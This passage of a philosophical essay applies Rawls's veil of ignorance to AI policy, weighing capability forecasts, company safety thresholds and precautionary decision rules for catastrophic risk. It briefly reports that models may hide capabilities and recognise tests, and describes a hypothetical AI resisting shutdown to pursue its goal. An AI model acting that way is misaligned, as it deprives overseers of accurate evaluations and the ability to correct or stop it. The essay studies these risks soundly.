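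| Subject of the forecast | Who made it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
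| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. One reason was that Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew whether the faster one would last.

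Some forecasts have been better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A separate panel, LEAP, did much worse on FrontierMath. Todd's 32%, given as a member of that panel, was for the end of 2026, a year later than the survey's forecasts, and most of the panel's forecasts were lower still. This makes it harder to set up a veil, because the two groups would have given the parties quite different descriptions of what AI can do.

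Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. These effects are closer to what the parties care about than results in mathematics are, because the scores in the example measure how good people's lives are. Someone who had foreseen the mathematics results and inferred that a third of the population would be out of work by 2026 would have given the parties a worse description than someone who had foreseen neither. Even with a perfect forecast of capabilities, the parties would still need to know how those capabilities affect people.

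AI may be improving faster than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If that is right, a description of AI that would once have stayed accurate for two years now stays accurate for about one.

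The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the headline suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR's investigators found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

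Given this record, no single level of capability counts as accepted knowledge. The parties can still know that informed people expect anything from modest systems to very powerful ones, and that recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low.

### Modest AI reverses the choice

How capable AI is can change which rule is better, even for the worst-off. Suppose AI makes some work quicker but replaces few people. The firms that build it then have smaller gains to share, but Rule B still needs offices to collect the money and programmes to pay it out. In this case, sharing costs more than it yields. The table compares this case with the original one.

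| Position | Number of people | Modest AI: Rule A | Modest AI: Rule B | Powerful AI: Rule A | Powerful AI: Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 60 | 52 | 100 | 70 |
| Users | 60 | 55 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Affected non-users | 30 | 45 | 43 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | | 52.5 | 48.1 | 58 | 55 |
| Lowest | | 45 | 43 | 20 | 40 |

If AI is modest, parties using maximin choose Rule A, because its lowest score is 45 and Rule B's is 43. If AI is powerful, they choose Rule B, because its lowest score is 40 and Rule A's is 20. Their concern for the worst-off is the same in both cases, so only the facts about the technology explain the different choice.

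The modest case also exposes a weakness in Gabriel's principle about gaps. Developers are 15 points ahead of non-users under Rule A and 9 points ahead under Rule B. A principle that simply favoured the smaller gap would therefore select Rule B, although Rule B leaves everybody worse off, including the non-users the principle is supposed to help. Rawls's parties feel no envy, so they would reject Rule B. Gabriel's stronger version, which favours whatever most benefits the least well off, correctly selects Rule A.

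### A rule with a condition in it

Parties who know only that AI may be modest or powerful can agree to keep Rule A if it is modest and use Rule B if it is powerful, so they don't have to guess which it will be. The next table gives the lowest score each policy allows.

| Policy | Lowest score if AI is modest | Lowest score if AI is powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Always Rule A | 45 | 20 |
| Always Rule B | 43 | 40 |
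| Rule A if modest, Rule B if powerful | 45 | 40 |

Maximin ranks the last two policies equally, since the worst outcome under either is 40. But the conditional rule gives everyone the same as Rule B when AI is powerful and more when AI is modest, so no party has a reason to reject it.

The parties can make this choice without knowing how likely powerful AI is, because the conditional rule leaves the worst-off at least as well off as either fixed rule would, whether AI turns out to be modest or powerful. They need only the general facts about how modest and powerful AI would affect people in each position. Adding the chance of a catastrophe would raise further questions, but the form of the rule could stay the same.

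Not all parties would want this condition. Parties who follow Harsanyi and know that there will be 30 non-users prefer Rule A in both cases because it has the higher average. They would accept the switch to Rule B only if powerful AI left more than 40 people in 100 as non-users, since Rule B would then have the higher average. Their conditional rule would therefore depend on the number of non-users as well as on AI's power. Buchak's moderately cautious parties, with the weights used earlier, prefer Rule A by about 50 to 46.5 if AI is modest and Rule B by 49.9 to 44.8 if it is powerful, so they would agree to the same condition as the followers of maximin.

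### What the condition requires

A conditional rule needs a list of the capabilities that might arise. A sensible list includes capabilities that most experts think remote, because forecasts can be wrong and an entry that never applies does little harm. The AI researchers in Todd's table thought AI was about thirty years from solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but it did so within two years. Many of them would have left that capability off a list for the next decade. A sensible list also includes a rule for what happens if AI can do something that nobody listed.

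The entries should describe effects on people where possible. The two cases in the example differ in how much non-users lose and how much there is to share, so "AI can do most paid office work for less than people charge" is a more useful entry than a test score. Gabriel's types of AI belong on the list too, since the same model might be harmless as a private assistant and dangerous as the sole judge of welfare claims.

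Second, the conditional rule is better than a fixed one only if the parties can reliably tell which case has come about. Suppose a test could indicate that AI is modest when it is powerful. The conditional rule would then keep Rule A and leave non-users at 20. A party who follows maximin would therefore go back to choosing Rule B in every case, which guarantees 40.

If the test fails to detect powerful AI, each non-user loses 20 points. If it wrongly classifies modest AI as powerful, each non-user loses 2, while users lose 5 and developers 8. Parties who care most about the worst-off would therefore start with Rule B and move to Rule A only on good evidence that AI is modest.

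They would also set a low threshold for switching from Rule A to Rule B. Real capabilities come in degrees. If every score in the table changed linearly from its modest value to its powerful one, Rule B would become better for non-users one eleventh of the way along. A threshold set halfway would leave non-users with 32.5 points under Rule A at that point, when Rule B would give them 41.5.

Developers have the opposite interest. They do better under Rule A whether AI is modest or powerful, so they gain whenever the test finds AI modest, and gain most when that finding is wrong. This is a strong reason not to let them run the test alone.

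### Thresholds in company safety policies

Several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already publish safety policies with conditions of this kind. These policies list dangerous capabilities and set out precautions for when a model reaches them. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration. The company can in principle test a single model for the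 first condition, but it can detect a change of pace only over a series of models.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. In a document published one day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

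Anyone writing a conditional principle can learn from how hard this threshold was to apply. One difficulty is choosing what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold before it doubles overall progress. Suppose growth in computing power and better methods each used to add one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing, better methods have to add three. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, tripling the output with the same computing takes nine (three squared) times the labour. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra very tentatively puts the figure at about ten. "Twice as fast" and "ten times as productive" could describe the same company in the same month,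 so a threshold would be useless unless it specified which measure it used, as Anthropic's policy does.

The measured range of 1.1 to 2.9 is also too wide to show whether progress has reached the threshold of twice the old pace. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

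There is also some evidence on how well Anthropic measures itself. METR (2026) had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this kind of risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company also called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in that version. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not have told from it how close the company was to a factor of two.

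A model's own behaviour can distort the results too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It also says that Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, and some details have to wait until people know more, but parties behind the veil would not let developers change the threshold that decides whether developers must share their gains.

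Outside measurement would help with several of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates computing power. The company also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside it with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The public would learn a good deal from these figures about how AI is developing, but not whether non-users are at 45 points or 20. To decide whether Rule A or Rule B should apply, the parties would also want statistics on wages, employment and access to services, preferably from a body that gains nothing from either rule.

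Even when progress is measured honestly, a benchmark shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted recognizing an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. The policy therefore lets the company act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This reintroduces forecasts into a rule whose main attraction was that it did not need them. Outsiders cannot judge these forecasts because the company has not published enough of the evidence.

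In the example, if the chance that AI is about to become powerful is forecast to be q, moving to Rule B early brings each non-user an expected gain of 20q points and an expected loss of 2(1 − q). The gain is larger whenever q exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Parties who put non-users first can therefore accept an early switch based on even a rather doubtful forecast of powerful AI. They should demand much better evidence before accepting a forecast that AI will stay modest, and they have little reason, after the past 18 months, to trust one.

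## Whether the parties know that AI could cause a catastrophe

Rules A and B both let developers release AI as soon as it works, and differ only in who receives the gains. Under a third rule, Rule C, developers may release a system only after it passes safety tests. Testing costs money and holds back useful products, so everyone fares worse under Rule C than under Rule B unless there is a catastrophe. Suppose that under Rules A and B there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves everybody with 0, and that the tests in Rule C prevent it entirely.

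| Position | Number of people | Rule A: firms keep the gains | Rule B: gains are shared | Rule C: release after safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 100 | 70 | 45 |
| Users | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Affected non-users | 30 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Average | | 58 | 55 | 45 |
| Lowest | | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Everyone, after a catastrophe | 100 | 0 | 0 | Does not occur |

### Hiding the danger, revealing it or giving the odds

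If the parties do not know that a catastrophe is possible, they see only the scores for ordinary life. On those scores, every position does better under Rule B than under Rule C, so even the most cautious party would reject the safety tests. The danger is relevant to the choice, and knowing about it would not help any party favour itself. Only doubt about whether the danger is real could justify hiding it from them.

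If the parties know that a catastrophe is possible but not how likely it is, they can still use maximin. If they apply it outright, to the worst thing that could happen to anyone, they will pick Rule C, because its worst outcome is 35, while the other rules could leave people with 0. They will pick Rule C whether the chance of catastrophe, p, is one in two or one in a billion.

Parties who maximise expected utility need to assign a probability to catastrophe. They could use the principle of insufficient reason and treat catastrophe and safety as equally likely, which lowers Rule A's average to 29, below Rule C's 45. But if they counted catastrophe as one of five equally likely outcomes for AI, Rule A would average 46.4 and rank first. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing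 about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal.

If the parties know p, the point at which they switch to Rule C depends on how they choose.

| How the parties choose | Rule they prefer when p is very small | They switch to Rule C when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outright maximin | Rule C | 0 |
| Buchak's method, with squared weights | Rule B | 8.6% |
| Highest expected share for the worst position | Rule B | 12.5% |
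| Expected utility | Rule A | 22.4% |

If p is the chance of catastrophe, Rule A's expected utility is 58(1 − p), which falls to Rule C's 45 when p is 13/58, or 22.4%. Parties who want to maximize the expected share of the worst position compare 40(1 − p) for non-users under Rule B with 35 under Rule C. These are equal when p is 12.5%. Parties using Buchak's method can treat the chance of catastrophe and the chance of being each person as one lottery, which gives Rule B a score of 49.9(1 − p)² and Rule C a score of 41.7.

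Two of these methods give priority to the worst-off, but they give different answers whenever p is between zero and 12.5%. Under outright maximin, the parties judge a choice by the worst event that could happen. Under the other method, they judge it by the prospects of the worst-off group, and would risk everyone's survival if that raised the group's average share. Anyone who claims that Rawls's parties would insist on safety tests should say which method they mean.

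### Extinction and the veil over positions

In the earlier comparisons, the veil protected non-users because any party might turn out to be one. Extinction kills developers, users and non-users alike, so a party that learned its position would learn nothing about its chance of surviving. Hiding positions therefore gives no protection against extinction, and the choice depends on what the parties know about the odds of extinction. Positions still affect how much a party gives up for safety, since a developer loses 25 points in moving from Rule B to Rule C and a non-user loses only 5.

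A smaller disaster would harm some people more than others. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals for a month, for example, the people who could not afford treatment abroad would suffer most. A party who might be one of them would have the usual reason to protect them.

Some disasters could be worse for everyone than extinction. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons count a worldwide system of oppression from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe. Life under it might deserve a score below 0. If the score were −100, parties maximising expected utility would switch from Rule A to Rule C at about 8.2% instead of 22.4%. The score of 0 in the example also leaves out the loss of all future generations, and counting that loss would lower the threshold further.

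### Gardiner's precautionary principle

The precautionary principle requires protection against serious harm before anyone has established how probable it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives three motives for adopting such a principle: to stop regulators from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, to express moral concern for things such as health and the environment, and to choose rationally when the odds are unknown. Parties behind the veil look after their own interests, so the third motive matters most to them.

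The precautionary principle has many versions. The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement of 1992, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, calls this a weak version because it only stops people from ignoring risks that science has not yet confirmed, and still lets them weigh costs against benefits. A strong version, adopted at a conference on endangered seas in 1994, would stop an activity over even a small doubt about its safety if the worst case were serious enough.

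Clarke argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves, because precautions can also end badly. In an example he takes from the philosopher Neil Manson, deep cuts in American carbon emissions could conceivably lead to a depression, then to unrest and finally to a dictatorship. A strong principle would therefore require the government both to cut emissions and not to cut them. Likewise, a strong principle might forbid releasing an AI system because it could escape control, and also forbid delaying it because people might need it to stop a pandemic.

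The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), avoids the contradiction by comparing options. Clarke explains that, under this version, people should follow maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold: there are no reliable odds, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic.

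In an illustration from Gardiner that Sunstein retells, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. But many people might take the risk if the chance of being shot were only one in ten million, so the argument for the safer option depends on not knowing the odds.

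In the three-rule example, a catastrophe is clearly unacceptable, and the parties may have no reliable odds. It is harder to say whether they care about gains above Rule C's guaranteed 35. Moving to Rule B gains a non-user only 5 points but a user 10, and those points could stand for an operation or a decent pension. If they do, Gardiner's principle does not apply, and the parties need another argument for safety tests.

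Clarke makes a similar objection about genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could secure the world's food supply, and opponents usually reply that the crops won't do this or that other methods would. Gardiner takes these replies to mean that the potential gains matter little. Clarke finds this implausible, because people would hardly argue at such length about a goal they thought unimportant. He concludes that Gardiner's principle is consistent but covers far fewer cases than advocates of precaution want.

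AI is more like the crops than the $50. People who oppose safety tests usually do so because they expect AI to cure diseases and make the world richer, and people who support the tests mostly want those things too. A defender of Gardiner could answer that tests only delay these gains. That answer holds if the delay is short and the tests eventually let good systems through, but a general principle cannot guarantee this.

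Other critics doubt that any single rule can express precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (Thalos, 2009) compares precaution to navigation, where a crew needs different precautions at different stages of a voyage. The comparison suits AI fairly well, since precautions include testing a system before release, monitoring it in ordinary use and keeping the means to switch it off. Maximin gives little guidance on how to combine them.

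There is also a formal problem. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends earlier proofs by Martin Peterson that precautionary principles conflict with other rules of rational choice. One version of the principle has two parts:

1. If one option is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, reject it.
2. If both are equally likely to cause one, rule out neither.

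Suppose two testing schemes each leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of giving everybody 50 and a 39% chance of giving everybody 40, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The second part of the principle permits either scheme, but common sense and a condition Stewart borrows from Peterson require the one more likely to give people 50.

Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution could drop the second part and compare benefits when the dangers are equal, but also proves an inconsistency for a formulation without that part. These results hold even when people cannot compare some probabilities or outcomes, so defenders cannot avoid them by saying that the odds of an AI catastrophe are too obscure to measure.

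### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein has written about worst cases for many years and is no friend of maximin in general. In *Maximin* (2020) he called it "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy, because it will probably leave people worse off. He accepted the rule under four conditions:

1. The worst case is very bad and fairly probable.
2. The worst case is very improbable, but so bad that avoiding it is still worth the cost on average.
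3. Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, which he describes as a distribution with a fat tail.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds little. In the example, parties who maximise expected utility have a reason to choose Rule C when p is 30%. Even a tiny p would give them a reason if the catastrophe were bad enough. If it scored −10,000, they would switch to Rule C at a p of about 0.13%.

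A fat tail is easy to imagine for AI. If people could correct every system that was slightly out of control but no system that was far out of control, there would be many harmless failures, perhaps one fatal failure, and little in between. Records of past accidents would then be a poor guide to the danger. The fourth condition matters most behind a Rawlsian veil, and Sunstein discussed it at length four years later.

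By then Sunstein had AI in mind. He asked whether the probability of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years was 10, 20, 40 or 60%, and thought nobody had a sound basis for an answer. Economists such as Milton Friedman denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replied that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, for example about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds, and the same is true of people.

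Another common objection to maximin is that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would use it. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases where there really are no odds, because people then have no odds to ignore. He grants that the objection has some force when people know that the probability lies in a narrow, low range.

He still wanted officials to ask, before following maximin, how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly even when they don't know the probabilities. Suppose allowing a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, but most governments could easily bear the loss, so they should probably allow it. By this standard the case for Rule C is good, because 0 is far below 20 and each non-user gives up only 5 points compared with Rule B. The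 case is weaker if the 10 points each user gives up represent something the user badly needs.

Following maximin for every danger would also be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and lesser but still very bad harms of known probability. If the society spent heavily on preventing each catastrophe, it might have nothing left to prevent a lesser harm with a 90% chance of happening. Parties choosing principles for AI should therefore remember that money and attention spent on AI safety can't also go toward preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

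### When safety tests are not perfect

So far we have assumed that the tests in Rule C remove the danger completely, but no real test could guarantee that. A system might behave well during testing and badly after release, or a developer might break the rule. If Rule C leaves even a tiny chance of catastrophe, the worst outcome under all three rules is 0. Outright maximin then ranks the rules equally, even if the chance of catastrophe is 40% under Rule A and one in a million under Rule C.

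A natural way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 20 under Rule A, 40 under Rule B and 35 under Rule C. The parties would then choose Rule B and give up the tests, however many catastrophes the tests would prevent. A decision rule that ignores probabilities gives no weight to making a disaster less likely unless it becomes impossible, and most real precautions only make disasters less likely.

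The change has little effect on the methods that use probabilities. If Rule C leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, Buchak's parties switch to it at 9.5% instead of 8.6%. Parties who maximise the worst position's expected share switch at 13.4%, and parties who maximise expected utility switch at 23.2%.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, works through a choice of this sort. An industrious policy leaves a 5% chance of drastic warming, and a precautionary one leaves 1%. For the people who would live through it, the warming scores −10,000 under either policy. If it doesn't happen, they get 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one. The industrious policy has the better average, −25 against −100. But if the chance p of avoiding the warming is weighted as p^2.5, which Buchak considers reasonable, the scores are about −764 and −248, so the precautionary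 policy scores higher. Maximin can't rank the two policies, because both have a worst case of −10,000.

Buchak prefers this approach to the usual precautionary principle because it needs no sharp line between serious and less serious harm, and because it always takes the drawbacks of precautions into account. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak also separates two reasons for concentrating on worst cases: people do not know the odds, and they may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they do. Buchak thinks the second reason better supports both precaution and the difference principle. If so, the case for safety tests would survive telling the parties the odds of an AI catastrophe, although they would need some odds, or at least a range, to apply the method.

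### The harm that delay does

Rule C lowers the average by 13 points compared with Rule A, and part of that loss may be deaths. Clarke reports Sunstein's standard example of a new drug. Strict testing protects patients if the drug is harmful, but if it works, some patients die while they wait for it. Stewart mentions the same choice for AI, where slowing research might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in life for millions of people.

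Deaths from delay create a further difficulty for outright maximin. A party who cares only about its own share loses its life whether AI kills everyone or the party dies of a disease because a cure came too late. If even one of the 100 people would die because Rule C delayed a treatment, the worst individual outcome under Rule C would also be 0, and the rules would tie again under maximin. The parties can still see that extinction would kill all of them and the delay only one, but they have to weigh probabilities or count people to use that difference.

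The harm from a delay depends heavily on its length. Suppose Rule C's scores applied for only a quarter of each person's life, after which developers released safe AI and shared the gains as under Rule B. The average would be 52.5, and parties who maximise expected utility would switch from Rule A to this temporary version at 9.5%. Parties who put the worst position first would accept it at about 3%. Parties who would refuse a principle that allows open-ended testing could therefore support one that limits how long testing may take, provided that the deadline did not lead developers to release unsafe systems.

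Sunstein also warns against ignoring "miracles", very large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. Suppose that, if no catastrophe occurred, Rule A had a 5% chance of leading to cures and abundance worth 300 points to everyone. Its average without a catastrophe would rise from 58 to about 70, and expected utility would favour Rule C only if p were above 35.8%. Outright maximin would still choose Rule C, because good outcomes do not affect its ranking.

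Opponents of regulation often argue that governments should wait before restricting AI, because uncertainty tends to shrink over time and later rules may be better. This is good advice when an early mistake can be undone. A government can relax a safety test that proves too strict, although that won't help people who died waiting for something the test delayed. But if the lack of a test leads to human extinction, the mistake can't be corrected.

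### What existential risk does to the case for democracy

Knowledge of catastrophic risk can affect principles that are not about technology. Porter and Gibbons argue that this knowledge gives Rawls's parties a reason to reject democracy as a requirement of justice.

Their argument starts from facts they think the parties would know. Most existential catastrophes are unlikely in any given year, lie far in the future and are hard to understand without technical knowledge. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to compare how political systems cope, so the best available guide is how well each system makes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Democracy has known weaknesses in this respect. Voters have little incentive to study politics or question their own side, and politicians gain more from policies whose benefits arrive before the next election. The parties would want earlier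 generations to have followed principles that did not hinder efforts to prevent a catastrophe, so they have reason to doubt a principle that rules out every alternative to democracy.

Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who must bet on several horse races before he has time to study the horses. He sees that one colt has three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse shape, but he has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. The parties would therefore leave room for experiments, such as choosing legislators by lot or giving better-informed citizens more political power. These experiments would have to respect all the other liberties in Rawls's two principles, so autocracy would remain unjust.

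The claim is only that the parties have some reason to drop the requirement, which other considerations might outweigh. That caution is justified because doubt about democracy is not evidence that a lottery or a council of experts would do better, and taking votes away has its own dangers. A ruling group that no longer needs votes might refuse to give them back. Parties who worry about irreversible harm should worry about that too, since any of them could turn out to be among the people who lost the vote.

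Porter and Gibbons regard asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as uncontroversial dangers, but they say that people still debate whether AI with the wrong values belongs on the list. Their case against requiring democracy doesn't need the AI example because the other dangers are enough, but the choice between Rule B and Rule C depends on the disputed danger from AI.

### A legal duty to act on a disputed danger

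Lawyers have dealt with disputed dangers before. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which courts and treaties have extended from the environment to public health.

They distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers that scientists accept as possible but cannot measure, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the last group, but they think states should still act, because by the time there is proof it may be too late. They recall that the spokesman for a group of small island states said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," when those states asked for action on climate change in the early 1990s, when the science was less settled.

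Critics answer that AI's benefits are certain and its existential dangers speculative, so a fair weighing of costs and benefits would reject regulation for now. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law requires only that measures be cost-effective, meaning the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety, and not that the benefits of safety exceed the costs. They also turn to Sunstein, whom opponents of precaution often cite. His 2005 book proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and they argue that this principle justifies regulating AI. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) likewise holds that policymakers should address AI's risks now, even though those risks are hard to quantify.

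This reply to the critics is weaker if the principle takes account of costs. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) describes several versions of Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm. Under the mildest, regulators only have to consider very unlikely catastrophes. Under a stricter one, they pay for a margin of safety, as people pay for insurance, and accept a smaller margin where safety is expensive. Under the strictest, they try to eliminate the worst case. Only the last comes close to maximin, so someone could accept an anti-catastrophe principle and still think Rule C too costly.

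Rule C most resembles a demanding reading of the law under which developers must show their systems are safe before selling them. Druzin and colleagues favour reversing the burden of proof in this way, partly because developers hold most of the relevant information, but admit that the idea does not yet have enough international support. Courts have also not settled whether the precautionary principle binds states generally.

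The law often allows states to act even where it does not require them to. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has ruled that a government setting health policy may rely on a respected minority of scientists. That is a lower standard than Rawls's requirement of wide acceptance. But a government that follows the minority can change its mind or be voted out, while the parties behind the veil choose principles permanently.

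### Whether the danger counts as a general fact

Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus among AI experts on whether AI threatens human survival. Most of the experts who warn of extinction say that the risk is unclear and that nobody should dismiss it, but they do not call extinction likely. Forecasts of how soon AI could match human intelligence have also differed widely. Druzin and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought in 2023 that it might take a few years, perhaps a decade. They also cite a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who put the chance of transformative AI of this kind by 2043 at 0.4%.

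AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against the 0.4% figure. But people who agree about the pace of progress can still disagree about how likely strong AI is to escape control, because the pace does not determine that likelihood. No single value of p would be acceptable to all of them, so giving the parties one number would mean taking sides.

Druzin and colleagues say that people generally agree the risk of an AI catastrophe is above zero, and report a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some still deny this, including a technology industry group that told California's legislature such scenarios had no basis in reality. But a general fact needs only wide acceptance, not unanimity. The claim that AI might cause a catastrophe is probably accepted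 widely enough now to count as one, but the claim that it probably will is not.

Mere possibility is a low bar, however, because almost anything is possible. Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, describes a common requirement that a feared catastrophe be at least minimally plausible before anyone takes precautions. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic serves the same purpose, but Clarke notes that Gardiner admits to little progress in defining which outcomes are realistic. For AI, one workable test is whether informed people can describe how the disaster would happen and point to evidence for some of the steps. For example, Druzin and colleagues describe an AI that resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goal, and researchers can look for that behaviour in tests.

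The parties can then learn that informed people consider a catastrophe possible, along with the range of their estimates. A range is often enough to show which rule each method favours. If every credible estimate of p were above 25%, all the methods in the earlier table would favour Rule C. If every estimate were between 1 and 5%, only outright maximin would. Sunstein calls this partial knowledge "bounded uncertainty" and recommends calculating the break-even point and checking which side of it the range falls on.

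When the range includes the break-even point, the parties have to decide how much weight to give the highest estimate. One method, which Farber describes, is to take a weighted average of an option's best and worst expected results. If estimates of p run from 1% to 40%, parties who otherwise maximise expected utility will choose Rule C when they put more than about 55% of the weight on the highest estimate. Parties who care most about the worst position need to put only about 30% on that estimate.

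The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal. If the experiment's designers excluded the most worried experts as unrepresentative, and the range shrank to 1–10%, both groups would reject Rule C whatever weight they chose.

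## Whether the parties know if they are developers, users or neither

A Rawlsian veil would hide from each party whether it is a developer, a user or an affected non-user, because people who know their role can favour themselves. For example, many of the people who know most about AI's dangers work for the companies that build it. Their estimates may be honest and well informed, but a safety rule also affects their jobs and profits, and it may hurt their rivals more than it hurts them. The parties still have to compare rules that treat developers and users differently, so they need to know something about what each group does.

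### A vote among people who know their roles

Suppose the 100 people in the example know their roles and are choosing between Rules A and B. If everybody votes for the rule that suits them, the developers and users choose Rule A, the non-users choose Rule B, and Rule A wins by 70 votes to 30.

People who know their roles can vote in a rule that is worse both on average and for the worst-off, because a majority vote takes no account of how much each person gains or loses. Rule A has the higher average here, so a utilitarian might think the vote does no harm. But if AI products were less useful than expected and users got only 61 under Rule A instead of 70, they would still vote for it, because Rule B gives them 60. Rule A would win by the same margin, even though its average would be 52.6 compared with 55 for Rule B, and non-users would still get 20.

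Besides their ten votes, developers have the power to refuse to build AI. Suppose everybody would score 35 if AI did not exist. Developers could threaten not to build it unless users accept terms that leave them at 36, instead of the 60 they would have under Rule B. A user who believed the threat would have to choose between 36 and 35. Developers would also lose a good deal by carrying out the threat, so users might get better terms by rejecting these. Still, control of the technology would affect the terms, much as property did in Locke's contract. A party that doesn't know its role can't use this power, because it may turn out to be one of the users.

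Rawls required the parties to agree unanimously, but unanimity would not solve the problem if they knew their roles. Non-users could veto Rule A, which leaves them worse off than they would be without AI, and developers could veto Rule B. The outcome would then depend on who could hold out longer, which is unlikely to be the worst-off people.

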